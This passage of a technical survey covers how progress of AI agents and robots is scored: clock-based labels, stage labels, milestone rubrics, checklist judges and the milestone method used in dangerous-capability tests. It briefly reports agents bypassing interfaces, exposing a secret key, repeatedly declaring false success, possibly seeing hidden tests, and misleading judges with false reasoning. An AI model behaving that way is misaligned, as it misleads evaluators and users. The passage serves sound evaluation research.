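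*MASPRM* (2025), a PRM for teams of cooperating agents, allows a clearer measurement because each dataset has one PRM trained on it and another trained on a related dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by the agents' own probabilities solved 62.5%. A PRM trained on GSM8K raised this to 82.9%, and one trained on the harder MATH problems raised it to 73.6%. The PRM trained on MATH thus gave 54% of the gain from the one trained on GSM8K. For the other three pairs in the paper, the share is between 58% and 59%. These are question-answering tasks, and I expect less of the gain to carry over between, say, a web shop and a database.

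Results with new agents are better than one would expect from the policy argument alone. *MASPRM* trained its model on runs by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it unchanged with agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Search guided by the trained model scored 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than search guided by the agents' own probabilities. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, progress advantage from the small Gemma 4 model predicted the success of airline runs by two larger Qwen models with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727. The Qwen models' scores for their own runs had AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.739, so the outside scorer did about as well on these 50 tasks.

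Xia and colleagues applied their reward model to five other agents, and the average improved for all of them. The gain was 2.9 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.6 for one with 70 billion. They describe this as a weak agent's experience helping a stronger one. Part of the gain may instead come from the strong agent probably producing more good runs among its five, which would give any reasonable selection method more good runs to choose from.

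The averages also hide one bad failure. On a set of database-query tasks, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent scored 80.0 by itself but 48.3 when the reward model chose among its runs. The same reward model had helped the Llama agents with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on those tasks. A developer who switched from Llama to Qwen could not have detected the problem from the scores alone and would have needed a batch of Qwen runs with known results.

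## Can progress be learned from the timing of successful demonstrations?

Estimating the chance of success takes many runs with known results. On a physical robot, each of those runs takes real time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. Robotics laboratories do have plenty of demonstrations, which are videos of a robot completing a task, usually with a person steering it. The cheapest way to get progress labels from such a video is to read the clock. If the video has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

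$$y_t = \frac{t}{T},$$

so the frame at second 25 of a 100-second video counts as 25% complete. Engineers then train a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to predict this number from the frames and the written instruction. Nobody has to annotate anything.

The label measures how far into a successful demonstration a frame occurs, not the share of the task completed or the chance of success. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average label of frames that look alike. If all demonstrations take the same route at a similar pace, this average is a decent estimate of the share completed.

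The method is still in use. *ProgVLA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small robot controller with a version that counts the time left and assumes that every demonstration succeeded. The predicted progress helps set how much weight each demonstrated action gets in training. Removing the progress objectives lowered average success on a simulated benchmark by 2.3 points, from 91.1%. So even a crude signal based on time can help a robot learn, but this result doesn't show whether a user could rely on the predicted progress during a run.

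### Shuffled frames, pairs of frames and stages

An early variant needed no robot training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to give a completion percentage for each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages however well the robot had done. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles every frame except the first, which stays in place because many videos would look just as plausible backwards.

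GVL's test metric was value-order correlation, the rank correlation between its predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. This ranges from −1 to 1 and was mostly high on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. But in these tests GVL was given the whole video, including the end, so it wasn't judging progress mid-task.

VLAC, a model by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, compares two frames and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. For frames $i$ and $i+\Delta t$, the training label is

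$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i},$$

the fraction of the remaining time that passes between them. In a 100-second video, going from second 40 to second 70 uses up 30 of the remaining 60 seconds, so the label is 0.5. Training also includes the same pairs in reverse order, with negative labels, and pairs with the wrong instruction, labelled 0. Zhai and colleagues state their assumption openly: each training video shows a successful and efficient run, so progress rises with time.

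That assumption breaks down when the pace varies. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that in videos of T-shirt folding, a fully flattened shirt could have a clock label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. In their method, people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. If stage $k$ takes up a fraction $\bar\alpha_k$ of a demonstration on average, a frame that is a fraction $\tau$ of the way through that stage gets

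$$y = \sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau.$$

If flattening takes half the time on average, a flat shirt gets a progress score of 0.5, whether the robot took 20 seconds or 80 to flatten it. The trained model first identifies the stage and then estimates the position within it.

In a test on 36 runs by real robot policies, SARM correctly classified 35. ReWiND, an earlier model trained on labels based on elapsed time, correctly classified 27, and GVL 11. SARM still relies on elapsed time within each stage, and Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that contained serious mistakes. They played parts of videos backwards to teach the model what a setback looks like. Without that step, SARM correctly classified 30 of the 36 runs.

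The stages also have to be defined and marked separately for each task. *SARM2* (2026) reduces this work by recognizing 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share.

### A dropped object that counts as progress

In an invented 100-second demonstration, a robot grasps a cup at second 30 and drops it at second 50. The cup lands where it started, and by second 70 the robot has picked it up again and carried it back to the point where it was dropped. The robot did 20 seconds of work twice, so the task needed only 80 seconds of useful work. The last column gives the share of that work done.

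| Moment | Clock label | Useful work done |
|---|---|---|
| Second 30, grasping the cup | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Second 50, just before the drop | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second 50, just after the drop | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Second 60, carrying the cup again | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Second 70, back where it was | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Second 100, finished | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drop undid a quarter of the work, but the labels keep rising by 0.01 a second. Comparing pairs of frames does not help, because a pair with one frame from before the drop and one from after it still has a small positive label.

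A few demonstrations like this would do little harm among thousands of clean ones, because the model learns averages. The lack of failed attempts is a bigger problem. Every training video ends at 1, so none shows a robot that stays stuck at 0.4. If a robot spends a minute pushing against a jammed drawer, the model has no training examples from which to learn that the score should stop rising.

Playing demonstration videos backwards provides some examples in which the progress label decreases, but they don't look like real failures. In a reversed video of a robot picking up a cup, the gripper lowers the cup smoothly back to the table, whereas in a real failure the cup slips and falls.

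### Labels that fall and recover

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset, ReSTEP, that keeps runs with mistakes. It has 3,156 runs, 263 of them with mistakes, of one type of robot on two tasks, turning parcels to expose the label and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages and the exact frames of each error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

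During an error the label falls, and afterwards it climbs more steeply, so that it still reaches the right value at the end of the stage. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which the label was rising, $v$ its value when the error begins and $L$ the length of the error, the rate of fall is

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right).$$

If an annotator treats the cup demonstration as a single stage and marks seconds 50 to 60 as the error, the label falls from 0.50 to 0.40 during the error, then rises by 0.015 a second to reach 1 at the end. This is much better than a steady rise, but the fall depends on how long the error lasted, not on how much work it undid, so smashing the cup in one second would lower the label by only 0.01.

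The REMORA model carries a small visual memory from frame to frame, because an empty gripper looks much the same before a grasp and after a release. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels. If the probabilities peak at progress levels 0.1 and 0.9, averaging them would give a meaningless 0.5, so the model uses the peak nearest to its previous estimate.

The comparison below uses a version of SARM trained on the same labels. The error is the average distance from the label on a scale of 0 to 1.

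| Task and model | Average error | Rank correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels, SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles, SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

Only one of the 196 parcel test runs contains any mistakes, so the parcel result is almost no evidence of how REMORA handles them. In the bottle test, 25 of the 120 runs contain mistakes. REMORA's advantage in accuracy on that test is slight, and SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's curves are much smoother on both tasks. Choosing the nearest peak did matter for the bottles, where taking the median of the predicted distribution instead raised the error to 0.060. Every run in the dataset eventually succeeds, so these results don't show what the model would do when a robot fails permanently.

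Other methods include setbacks in their training. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of 114 methods, describes three of them. DenseReward trains on simulated failures and recoveries. ReTVL learns from preferences around retries that people have marked. World Value Models repeats or reverses stretches of video and adjusts the labels to match.

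*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of labels based on elapsed time with labels based on the state of the task. Yuheng receives a few frames from one successful demonstration, each marked with a percentage, and places new frames on that scale. AI models labelled its 16,321 training runs, which include failures, using a written description of each task's stages.

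The test covered 1,101 runs of 90 unfamiliar tasks, and about 60% of the runs were unsuccessful. Liu and colleagues measured how often the model agreed with human-reviewed labels about which of two moments was further along and about how the run ended. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 75.7%. When trained on clock labels, the same design scored only 58.5%, while a smaller version scored 62.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned the clock shortcut more thoroughly. The clock version was also trained only on successful runs, so its lower score may be partly due to the lack of failed runs in its training data.

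In one test run, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box. Yuheng's score fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer, a rival trained on over a million runs, gave 71%. Training on synthetic failures doesn't guarantee good results, since DenseReward, which used them, averaged only 47.6% on the whole test. However, DenseReward had no reference frames, and the test labels follow Yuheng's labelling method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model given the same reference frames as Yuheng, reached 75.5%.

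### Which scores hold up on failed runs and new robots?

Liang and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, with failures that arose naturally. Their labels record which of the task's conditions are met at each moment, which approximates the share of the task completed. The label changed in 17,381 one-second intervals and fell in 1,702 of them.

The table compares some of these evaluators by GVL's correlation with the order of frames, computed here on successful runs, and by their F1 score for detecting falls. RoboReward grades a run from 1 to 5, and VLAC-Cut is a model trained on real failures and recoveries.

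| Evaluator | Correlation with time | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC, 8 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.169 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.898 | 0.366 |

Progress estimates that only tracked elapsed time would correlate perfectly with it, so a high correlation on successful demonstrations is poor evidence that a model can judge the state of the task. On runs where elapsed time and task state diverged, 17 of the 27 evaluators followed time more closely than task state in most cases.

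Even the best detector of falls in progress, GPT-6.1 Sol, was weak. About 74% of the falls it reported were real, but it found only 24% of all falls, even though it had seen how each video ended. When it compared two neighbouring frames, as a live monitor could, it found 36%, but two-thirds of its alarms were false. General models noticed dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones, because a neat placement looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction.

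Scores for finished runs were much better. Across 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete run 85% of the time, against 44% for a random choice. RoboReward almost never detected a setback, yet 93% of the runs it scored in the top tenth were fully complete, against 47% of all runs. These scores are good enough for choosing training videos, but a live monitor has to detect when something goes wrong.

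The same weakness limits attempts to diagnose failures from a progress curve, because a curve that simply rose with elapsed time would not show when a run stalled or lost progress. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest progress a run reached, how much it later lost and how long it stood still. In a bread-placing task, one robot policy typically got 93% of the way and then slipped back, while another stalled earlier.

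In their own test of 1,800 pairs of frames, Robo-Dopamine, a trained progress model, judged the direction of change correctly 83% of the time, compared with 66% for Gemini. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that a trained 3-billion-parameter model estimated progress better than general models such as GPT-5. By November, newer general models had caught up with or passed the specialized models in Liang and colleagues' tests, so the case for using one is weaker than at the start of the year.

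A demonstration helps VLAC a great deal on new robots. Zhai and colleagues tested it on RT1, a dataset whose robots and tasks are very different from those in VLAC's training data. Their measure, which combines the time correlations for videos played forwards and backwards, was about 0.71 without a demonstration and 0.93 with one. For a hand-held gripper filmed only from its own viewpoint, a demonstration raised the score from 0.51 to 0.76. On a dataset with both successful and failed runs, VLAC scored 0.89 on the successes and 0.44 on the failures, so its estimates become less orderly when things go wrong, though this doesn't show that they fall at the right moment.

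Yuheng reports a more direct but small test. It used four frames of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate as its reference, and gave final scores of 98% and 90% to successful runs by two different robot hands. The score for a run that dropped the cucumber peaked at 42% and ended at 1%.

### Agents that explore

Clock labels require successful demonstrations of similar work, done in a similar order and at a similar pace. Such demonstrations are rare in research and debugging. Suppose one agent spends 90 steps ruling out nine wrong explanations for a software fault and finding the right one, then fixes the fault in another 10. A second agent guesses the cause correctly after 10 steps and also needs 10 for the fix. When each agent finds the cause, it has 10 steps left, but the clock labels are 0.9 (90/100) for the first and 0.5 (10/20) for the second. A third agent that will never find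 the cause may look just like the first for 90 steps, and a model trained on the first agent's run would give it a steadily rising score.

Keeping only the quick, direct demonstrations would make the labels more consistent, but the model would have no examples of sensible exploration. Marking stages is also difficult. Chen and colleagues discarded any demonstration that lacked the full sequence of stages, but a researcher may go back from writing up to experimenting several times, or drop the original question.

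The method is better suited to routine work, such as entering invoices into the same form. A developer can check whether a task is suitable before training by comparing when successful runs reach the same intermediate state. If one run reaches it a fifth of the way through and another four-fifths of the way through, as with the flattened shirt, elapsed time is a poor label for progress.

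## How do milestone rubrics turn partial work into a number?

When elapsed time is a poor guide to progress, a developer can list the intermediate conditions that matter, give each a weight, and check which of them hold. This weighted list is a milestone rubric. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes a forerunner, AgentBoard, a benchmark with hand-written subgoals that reported a "progress rate" beside the usual success rate.

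The rubric's score is the completed share, except that milestone $k$ can have any score $r_k$ from 0 to 1 and the weights $w_k$ don't have to add up to 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal.

The weights can decide which run looks better. The table shows two invented runs of the customer-record migration, with two possible sets of weights.

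| Milestone | Run C | Run D | Equal weights | Weights by cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer is in the new system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No customer appears twice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoices point to the right customer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Staff have the right access | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment histories are attached | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

With equal weights, Run C scores 3/5 = 0.6 and Run D scores 2.5/5 = 0.5. With the second set of weights, Run C scores 3/10 = 0.3 and Run D scores 6/10 = 0.6. The second set would suit a company that can remove duplicates in an afternoon but would need weeks to rebuild its payment histories.

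Equal weights are a choice too, because each part's share of the score depends on how finely the author divides the task. If the author splits staff access into three checks, one per department, Run C's score rises to 5/7 (0.71) and Run D's falls to 2.5/7 (0.36), although neither database has changed. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses equal weights by default and gives the final goal more weight in some tasks.

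### Who writes the milestones, and what counts as meeting them?

For *OSWorld 2.0*, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, including the code that scores them. A coding agent then drafts tests for each rubric. Two other people complete the task and check whether the milestones cover the main work and have sensible weights. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, which often reveals solutions the annotators hadn't thought of.

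The annotators look for rubrics that are too lenient or too strict. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the rubric checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. A rubric can also reject a correct answer because of a harmless difference in formatting.

Rubrics differ in whether the order of the milestones matters. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state of the computer with every milestone, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them. Hu and colleagues limit the credit for conditions that depend on others, which suits a task such as submitting an expense claim, because a claim is of little use if its amounts are wrong.

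Checking the final state also leaves the agent free to choose its own route. Developers usually want this, but the check also accepts some routes that a user might object to. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by reading an application's internal data through the browser. One agent successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in it. *OSWorld 2.0* covers such side effects in separate safety reports, which have to be read alongside the milestone score.

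Programs do most of the checking. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a language model decides 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half the score of any one task. It uses lists of yes-or-no questions to judge things such as whether an email suits its context. The benchmark's developers accepted a grading prompt only after it had consistently separated correct examples from similar-looking wrong ones.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses only programs to score milestones. Some milestones are pass-or-fail, such as whether a service responds to requests. Others use a sliding scale. For example, a reproduced measurement earns less credit the further it is from the original. For games, the score can be the share of levels won.

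A program can still grade work incorrectly. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which an AI reviewer disagreed with hand-written checks on 1.4% of graded runs, but with tests taken from existing software projects on 32.4%.

### Which checks can run before the end?

A program can check at any time whether a file exists, a set of tests passes or a database contains the right records. A model can assess a draft email before the agent sends it. But the share of game levels won is provisional until the last level, and nobody can check a submission until the agent makes it.

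Some requirements also change during the task. In ten of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent receives new information while it works. In one, chat messages change the budget and the list of approved suppliers for a set of purchases. A milestone met at step 100 of that task may no longer be met at the end, even though the agent has undone nothing.

The first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench runs its grader only once, after the agent has stopped. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks and grades each three-hour run every 30 minutes. Grading partway through means the agent could see the hidden tests, because they enter the environment before it has finished working. The team therefore isolated the grader from the agent's processes, deleted the grader's files before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had seen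 the tests.

The half-hourly scores show how much change an early judgment would miss. Across 693 runs, the average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and 60 runs reached the pass mark of 0.95 only after the first check. In the full set, 42% of successes came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have dropped the model Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth, mainly because it takes over two minutes per step. In 65 runs, mostly games and puzzles, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier one.

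The grader also ran whenever an agent declared itself finished, and if the check failed, the agent had to keep working. Of these declarations, 92% came from runs that never passed. That figure overstates how often agents are wrong, because an agent that keeps failing can declare success many times in one run. MiniMax M3 averaged 58 declarations per unsolved run.

These mid-task scores are accurate because the grader has hidden tests and a reference solution. A company that gives an agent a new job has neither, so it could run only the checks its staff can write in advance.

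### Partial scores and finished tasks

Suppose a task has 27 milestones and an agent meets each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It will earn 90% of the credit on average but complete the task only 6% of the time, since $0.9^{27} \approx 0.06$.

Real failures are far from independent. If Claude Opus 4.8's 54.8% average on *OSWorld 2.0* came from failures scattered evenly over all milestones, the model would complete almost no tasks, but it completes about a fifth. The last column of the table gives the average credit on tasks the agent didn't complete, which is $(P-C)/(1-C)$ for a partial score $P$ and a completion rate $C$.

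| Benchmark and agent | Partial score | Fully completed | Credit on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 | 51% | 19.6% | 39% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 42.9% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finishes noticeably fewer tasks. Someone who wants a draft to complete by hand might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 is the better choice for finished work.

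Newer agents score much higher, but their partial scores still exceed their completion rates. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% on *OSWorld 2.0*, although that run used modified tasks and grading. An agent from Simular has 73.0% and 28.25%. The 72.6% that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, from a subset of the tasks. The research group Epoch AI plots the completion rate, which counts a task only if every milestone passes. Anyone comparing headline numbers therefore has to check whether each is a partial score or a completion rate.

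Partial scores are most useful when almost every agent fails. In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 10 of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so a completion rate could not rank those 10. Of 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 were in between. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but came close on five, scoring 0.94 on one. Across models, the rank correlation between average score and pass rate was 0.74, so the two measures often agree but can't replace each other.

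The gap between full-success and partial-credit scores depends partly on the rubric. Version 2.0 includes 30 tasks in which the agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of a hidden one, given only examples. Agents averaged 0.221 when only full success counted and 0.653 on a rubric with six successive stages. Making the early stages easier would raise the second score without any change in what the agents produced, so 0.653 doesn't mean that they did two-thirds of the work.

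### Checklists written from the task text

For most new tasks, nobody has prepared a rubric. A model can write one from the request alone, which is the closest that rubrics come to working without ground truth. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained small models to do this for web browsing. Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. After each proposed action it writes a short assessment and gives a probability that each item is done ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or not done ("No"). For a checklist of $L$ items, the score is

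$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes})+\tfrac12 P_l(\text{In Progress})\right],$$

which can then be averaged over several assessments.

Suppose a user wants the cheapest camera of a certain brand. The checklist might have four items: search for cameras, filter by brand, sort by price, and put the cheapest in the basket. If the model gives the first item 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.04 for "In Progress", that item contributes 0.97. If the other three contribute 0.50, 0.07 and 0.01, the score is 1.55/4, or about 0.39.

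Web-Shepherd judges progress without an answer key, but building it took a good deal of human work. Experts recorded how to complete the training tasks, and GPT-4o used those recordings to write the training checklists. The checklists are deliberately coarse so that they fit more than one way of doing a task. For example, they have one item for "filtering" rather than one for each filter.

To test such judges, Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench. At each step the judge is given five possible actions, one taken by an expert and four that the team rejected, and should score the expert's action highest. Mean reciprocal rank awards 1 if the expert's action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages these scores. Random guessing gives 0.457. A stricter measure is the share of tasks in which the judge is right at every step. These are the results for text input on WebArena,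 a set of simulated websites.

| Judge | Mean reciprocal rank, no checklist | Mean reciprocal rank, with checklist | Right at every step, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.344 | 0.600 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.697 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.546 | 0.523 | 5% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | – | 0.978 | 85% |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance. The checklist helped both GPT models a lot but slightly hurt Qwen, so a list of subgoals doesn't help a judge that can't apply it. Web-Shepherd's 85% seems to come from a set of only about 20 complete tasks, because every score in that column is a multiple of 5%. On three larger sets drawn from real websites, the same model was right at every step in 51% to 61% of tasks.

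WebRewardBench also supplies a reference checklist for each task, so its results measure how well a judge uses a good checklist and leave out the errors that a generated one would add. When Kim and colleagues tested checklists of different quality, better ones led to more accurate scores. One of the most common errors they found was an invented item, such as a filter that the website doesn't have. If one item in five is impossible, an accurate judge can't give even a perfect run more than 0.8.

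In a test of the whole method on 165 live tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and took the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. Its success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.6%. When GPT-4o-mini scored the actions instead, the success rate was 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. The evidence that the scores also track progress is a plot of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, in which the scores rose steadily for the successes and stayed fairly flat for the failures.

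### Items that quote the task, and judges that may abstain

Qin and colleagues try to prevent invented checklist items by requiring each item to quote the task's instructions word for word. People write the general rules once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses them to write a checklist for each task. A program then rejects any item whose quotation isn't in the instructions. The method uses some ground truth, because the model also reads the benchmark's official tests while writing the checklist, and 82.3% of the items correspond to one of those tests. The model doesn't see a reference solution or any of the runs.

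The judge, a second model (GPT-5.4-mini), reads the log of a run and marks each rubric item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only tool output and file contents count as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for saying that it has finished. The score is the number of "yes" items divided by the number of "yes" and "no" items. If the judge marks four items "yes", one "no" and three "abstain", the score is 4/5 = 0.8, based on five of the eight items. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 0.5. Qin and colleagues also report the share of items that the judge decided. A user needs both numbers, because a score of 1.0 may be based on a single item.

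On 4,455 finished runs from SkillsBench, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, the checklist score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.689. A single overall score from the same judge had an AUROC of 0.619 on the runs that both methods scored. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.002 to 0.118, so the checklist's advantage is likely but not certain. People who compared pairs of runs agreed with the checklist's ranking 73% of the time and with the overall score's ranking 61% of the time.

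The judge usually responded to changes in the evidence. When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for a "yes" with a plausible wrong value, the judge withdrew the "yes" in 78% of cases.

A log often doesn't contain enough evidence for anyone to judge the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and the failed run got the same score. People who saw only the logs of SkillsBench runs had the same difficulty, rating the progress of successful runs at 8.9 out of 10 and failed ones at 7.9. Access to the finished files might fix this, but better wording of the checklist would not.

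### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Milestones also have a quite different use, which is to estimate the chance of success on tasks so hard that an agent almost never completes them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Mary Phuong, proposed this "milestone method" in 2024 as part of their tests for dangerous capabilities. It assumes that the agent must pass a fixed series of stages in order. The testers start the agent many times at the beginning of each stage, as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

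$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n\mid M_{n-1}).$$

If the success rates for four stages are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimated success rate for the whole task is $0.8\times0.5\times0.2\times0.1=0.008$. At that rate, 100 attempts at the whole task would have a 45% chance of producing no successes. With 100 attempts at each stage, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.003, compared with 0.009 for the whole-task attempts. Both methods take a similar amount of work, since each stage attempt covers only part of the task.

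In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for success rates to be measured directly. They ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage. They counted successes in two ways. One required the agent to reach every milestone in the planned order, and the other considered only the final answer. The table shows half of the tasks.

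| Task | Milestone estimate | Measured, every milestone in order | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate gas volumes | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |

The measured rate was inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks when the agent had to follow the planned route. When only the final answer counted, it was inside for three, and the estimate was too low for all ten because the agents had found other ways to the answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with an unusually strict sequence, so they expect larger errors on work such as debugging, where an agent can often tackle the problems in any order.

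Underestimates are a serious problem when a test is meant to show that an agent can't do something dangerous. In one of the original tests, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages of a task called "Implement paper". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that the reported upper bound on the chance of success was below 1 in 2,700. Under the same assumptions, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of only about 1 in 12. Nearly all of the reassurance from the lower bound therefore depends on the assumption that the four stages are the only way to complete the task.

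For stages that the agent never passed, the original tests fell back on having an expert pick a useful action from several that the agent proposed. The formula for this method at least halves the estimated chance of success at every step, even if all the proposed actions are good. For the folder puzzles, it gave a success rate of 0.4%, when the true rate was 79%.

### When the whole is harder than its stages

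The product can also be too high. An agent that starts each stage from a clean, correct state doesn't have to live with its own earlier mistakes or search through a long history. Peng and colleagues propose measuring this effect directly. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it attempts them separately, the product predicts that it will complete all four $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time. If it actually does so 10% of the time, ordinary accumulation of errors can't explain the shortfall. They define the "horizon residual" as

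$$\Gamma_H=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}},$$

which here is $\ln(0.41/0.10)\approx 1.41$. A value of 0 would mean that the whole task was exactly as hard as its stages predict, and a negative value that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from errors.

If the testers record where the full runs fail, they can divide the residual among the stages. With $q_i$ for the success rate at stage $i$ from a clean start and $r_i$ for the rate in full runs that got that far,

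$$\Gamma_H=\sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}.$$

A large term for the third repair shows where the trouble surfaced, though an edit during the first repair may have caused it.

There is strong evidence that agents do better when each stage starts from a clean state. Peng and colleagues report results from ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of faults in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, a similar benchmark, agents scored around 80% or more on milestones attempted separately, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Neither benchmark multiplies its stage results to predict the result for the whole task, so it is unknown how much of these gaps comes simply from failures accumulating across stages. Peng and colleagues found no study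 that had made the full comparison, and their own paper is a proposal without new experiments.

The comparison also needs a lot of data. With ten attempts at each of the four repairs and 20 full runs, the standard error of the residual in the example would be about 0.74. The 95% interval would run from just below 0 to 2.9, a range that includes both no extra difficulty and a success rate 17 times lower than predicted.

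The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Højmark and colleagues continued each stage from the agent's own earlier work, so their estimates kept much of the burden of a real run, and the routes they left out made the estimates too low. A test that starts every stage from a perfect, human-made state removes that burden and may overestimate success, but it still ignores other routes. If an estimate matches the true rate, it may be only because the two errors cancel, and they might not cancel for another agent or task.

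## How well do language models judge progress step by step?

Many intermediate conditions are too vague or laborious to check with a program, and a check of the current state doesn't show which of the agent's actions helped. An LLM judge can read the record of the run instead. It usually receives the task, the agent's actions, and either screenshots or the text that the agent's tools returned. Many judges also receive the agent's written reasoning, although *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that false reasoning can mislead them. The judge returns a label or score for each step, often with a short explanation.

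In *OSWorld-Pro*, released in September 2026, Wang and colleagues have the judge answer four questions about every step of a computer task: which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible in the environment, whether the step makes progress towards it, and whether the step completes it.

In an example from the guidelines for human annotators, a user wants an agent to add a slide with a given title to the end of a presentation and save the file under a new name. If the agent clicks "New Slide" and the slide appears, that step targets a feasible subgoal, "create a slide at the end", and both advances and completes it. If the agent then looks again to confirm the slide is there, that step normally counts as no progress.

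People labelled one run for each of the 305 tasks, which have 2,814 subgoals in total. Each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility.

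### Good at completion, poor at progress

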